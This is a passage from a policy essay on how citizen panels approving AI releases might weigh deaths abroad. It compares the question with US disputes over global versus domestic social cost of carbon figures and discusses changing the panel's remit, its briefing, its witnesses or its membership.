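A panel that discounts harm to people abroad may still treat them better than whoever would otherwise decide. For a national decision, that would often be a government agency, and Americans have argued for years about how much weight their agencies should give to damage abroad.

The *social cost of carbon* is an estimate in dollars of the damage that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does. US agencies have used it to decide whether rules that cut emissions are worth their cost. From 2010 the federal government counted damage worldwide, but in 2017 the first Trump administration withdrew those estimates and counted only damage within the United States. *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, compares the two approaches. For a tonne emitted in 2020, the global estimate was $50 and the domestic estimate was $7, both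 in 2018 dollars. Both estimates use a discount rate of 3% a year, which means they count damage about 3% less for each year it lies in the future.

On these figures, someone with a foreign weight of w values avoiding a tonne at 7 + 43w dollars. A rule that costs $20 a tonne is worthwhile if

7 + 43w > 20, which holds when w is above about 0.3.

An official who uses the domestic figure in effect sets w to 0, whatever she feels about foreigners. The guidance she follows puts her in the same position as the panel member who thinks her job is to serve her own country.

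Supporting the global figure does not require a w of 1, however. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) lists reasons for using the global figure that appeal to American interests. For example, damage in other countries can hurt Americans too, and American emissions cuts may encourage other governments to make cuts that benefit Americans. Opponents doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate and think that federal agencies should concentrate on effects at home. Supporters of the global figure expect other countries to follow one that shows restraint, whereas people who believe in an AI race expect them to overtake it. Someone can hold either prediction about foreign governments with any w.

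The figure has since risen and fallen with the presidency. The Biden administration restored global estimates in 2021, and in 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) produced much higher ones, partly by using lower discount rates. Trump returned to office in January 2025 and ordered agencies to drop the estimates. Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, told agencies they would have to put a dollar value on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Clark also told them that, where the law requires them to consider emissions, they should consider only effects within the United States unless the law also requires them to consider effects abroad. The guidance ended the use of a Biden-era figure of $190 a tonne, according to Chemnick (2025), in *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*.

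So officials now use no figure at all rather than going back to $7, and damage to Americans tends to drop out of the calculation along with damage to everyone else. When the EPA repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026, it estimated savings of more than $1.3 trillion but did not estimate the costs to health and the environment, according to Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026). The agency had first withdrawn the basis for those standards, its 2009 finding that these emissions endanger the public. A coalition including Massachusetts and California challenged that withdrawal in March, and the case was still pending on 19 November 2026 (Jones, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*, 2026). If the coalition wins, the EPA will regain a legal basis for regulating vehicles, but the win will not by itself bring back the global estimate of damage.

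A panel would not have to be especially cosmopolitan to do better than this. If its deciding member had a w of 0.3, it would value a tonne at about $20, which is less than half the global figure but almost three times the domestic one. Little of the evidence on individuals suggests that most people give foreigners no weight, and the Swiss vote on company liability suggests that they give them some.

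Agencies have some advantages over panels, though. When an agency uses $7 instead of $50, everyone can see that it has left foreigners out, and its critics can attack the choice in court or at the next election. A panel that votes 60 to 40 never has to reveal its w, and its members may not know their own. Governments, unlike panel members, also have to deal with other governments afterwards. An official who cares nothing for Canadians may still avoid endangering them because Canada could retaliate.

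The comparison with carbon also has limits. Economists have spent decades estimating climate damage, and their global and domestic figures for carbon are at least comparable, but no agency has an equivalent figure for an AI catastrophe. In the Medicare case, neither a panel nor an agency had weighed the risk to Australians beforehand. OpenAI ran the agent and then decided when to tell them. Even a panel with a fairly low w might be better for people abroad than that arrangement, as long as the panel could stop the release.

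### Changing the panel

Organisers could try to get foreigners more weight by changing the panel's remit, its briefing, its witnesses or its members.

The organisers could include foreigners in the panel's remit by asking, "Should our country allow this system, considering everyone it may affect, in this country and others?" This wording would add no expense, and members could no longer excuse themselves by saying that harm abroad is outside their remit. Those who had given it less weight only because of their role could then vote as they would in private life. The Global Assembly's demands on behalf of poorer countries suggest that a wider remit can work, although most of its members came from those countries.

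Critics could call the question loaded because it suggests that a decent person will reach a particular answer. It would be less loaded if members were asked to consider foreigners without being told how much weight to give them. A national government may also ignore advice that it believes sacrifices its own voters, and then the wider remit will have achieved nothing. But a question about imposed harm doesn't require a government to abandon its duty to its citizens, because even Miller thinks that a nation may not injure foreigners for its own benefit.

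The briefing could put the expected deaths at home and abroad side by side, with a range for each. Members who had assumed that F was zero would correct their mistake, and those who discount harm to foreigners would at least know they were doing it.

Clark's objection to pricing carbon applies here too. He argued that very uncertain figures mislead the public when officials set them against costs they can measure more firmly. A figure of "9 million" that looks invented could mislead a panel in the same way, and it might frighten members into refusing a system that would have been safe. But without a number, members will probably assume zero. Giving a range such as "between 100,000 and 20 million deaths abroad, and the experts disagree about why" is clumsy but more honest than giving a single figure or none.

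The organisers would also have to decide whether to report domestic and foreign deaths separately. If the booklet gives only the system's total of 10,000 expected deaths, members cannot discount the foreign ones and in effect vote with a w of 1. If it gives 1,000 at home and 9,000 abroad, they can apply whatever weight they like. The single figure protects foreigners better, but it withholds information that members might reasonably want, and they would have good grounds to feel manipulated if they found out later.

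An official from Canberra could tell an American panel what it was like to learn in September about a breach that had happened in June. Such testimony would bring harm abroad into the panel's discussion, where Goyal and colleagues' findings suggest it may have more influence than on page 60 of a booklet. Foreign witnesses can also answer questions, correct mistakes and suggest ways to reduce the danger, such as a duty to warn foreign governments within a day.

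The witnesses need to appear before members have drafted anything, unlike those at the Global Assembly. They have no vote once they have left, and it is unclear who should testify about a catastrophe that has not happened. The organisers would have to choose among some 200 countries, and a witness from one that expects cheap medicines from the system may argue for releasing it. One official's account of a minor breach could make members worry too much about stolen files and too little about disease.

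People from other countries could join the panel with full voting rights. They might change citizens' minds, as immigrants seem to have done in some of the groups in Turku, but their votes would count even if they persuaded no one. Suppose that 55 of 100 citizens would approve the release, and that 20 of the 100, chosen at random, are replaced with people from the countries most at risk, who all vote against it. About 44 of the remaining 80 citizens still approve, and the release fails by 44 votes to 56. It would need the votes of 51 of the 80 citizens, or almost 64%, to pass. Adding foreign members thus has much the same effect as raising the threshold for approval.

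There is a serious democratic objection to including foreigners on the panel. Citizens have to live under the decision, pay for it and be accountable for it, and many will not see why a person from another country should vote on what their hospitals may use. Supporters reply that people who may die because of a decision have at least as strong a claim to take part in it as people who will only benefit. Those who accept this reply still have to choose which foreigners to invite, and 20 people cannot represent billions. There is also no reason to think the foreign members would be impartial. A member from Jakarta may count Indonesian lives fully and discount the host country's patients, who would lose their medicines if the panel refused.

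Foreign members may also say less than the organisers hope. One of a few foreigners on another country's panel might find it even harder to object than the Global Assembly member who kept quiet about the Chinese-owned coal plant. The organisers could instead give the same briefing to a second panel in an exposed country, and require the first panel to answer its objections in writing before voting. The citizens on the first panel would still cast the final vote, which avoids most of the objection from democracy, but they could read the second panel's objections and approve the release anyway.

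If panel members already know about the deaths abroad but care less about them than about deaths at home, a better briefing or a remit that mentions foreigners will probably do little. In that case, raising the threshold for approval or giving people abroad their own votes will protect them better.
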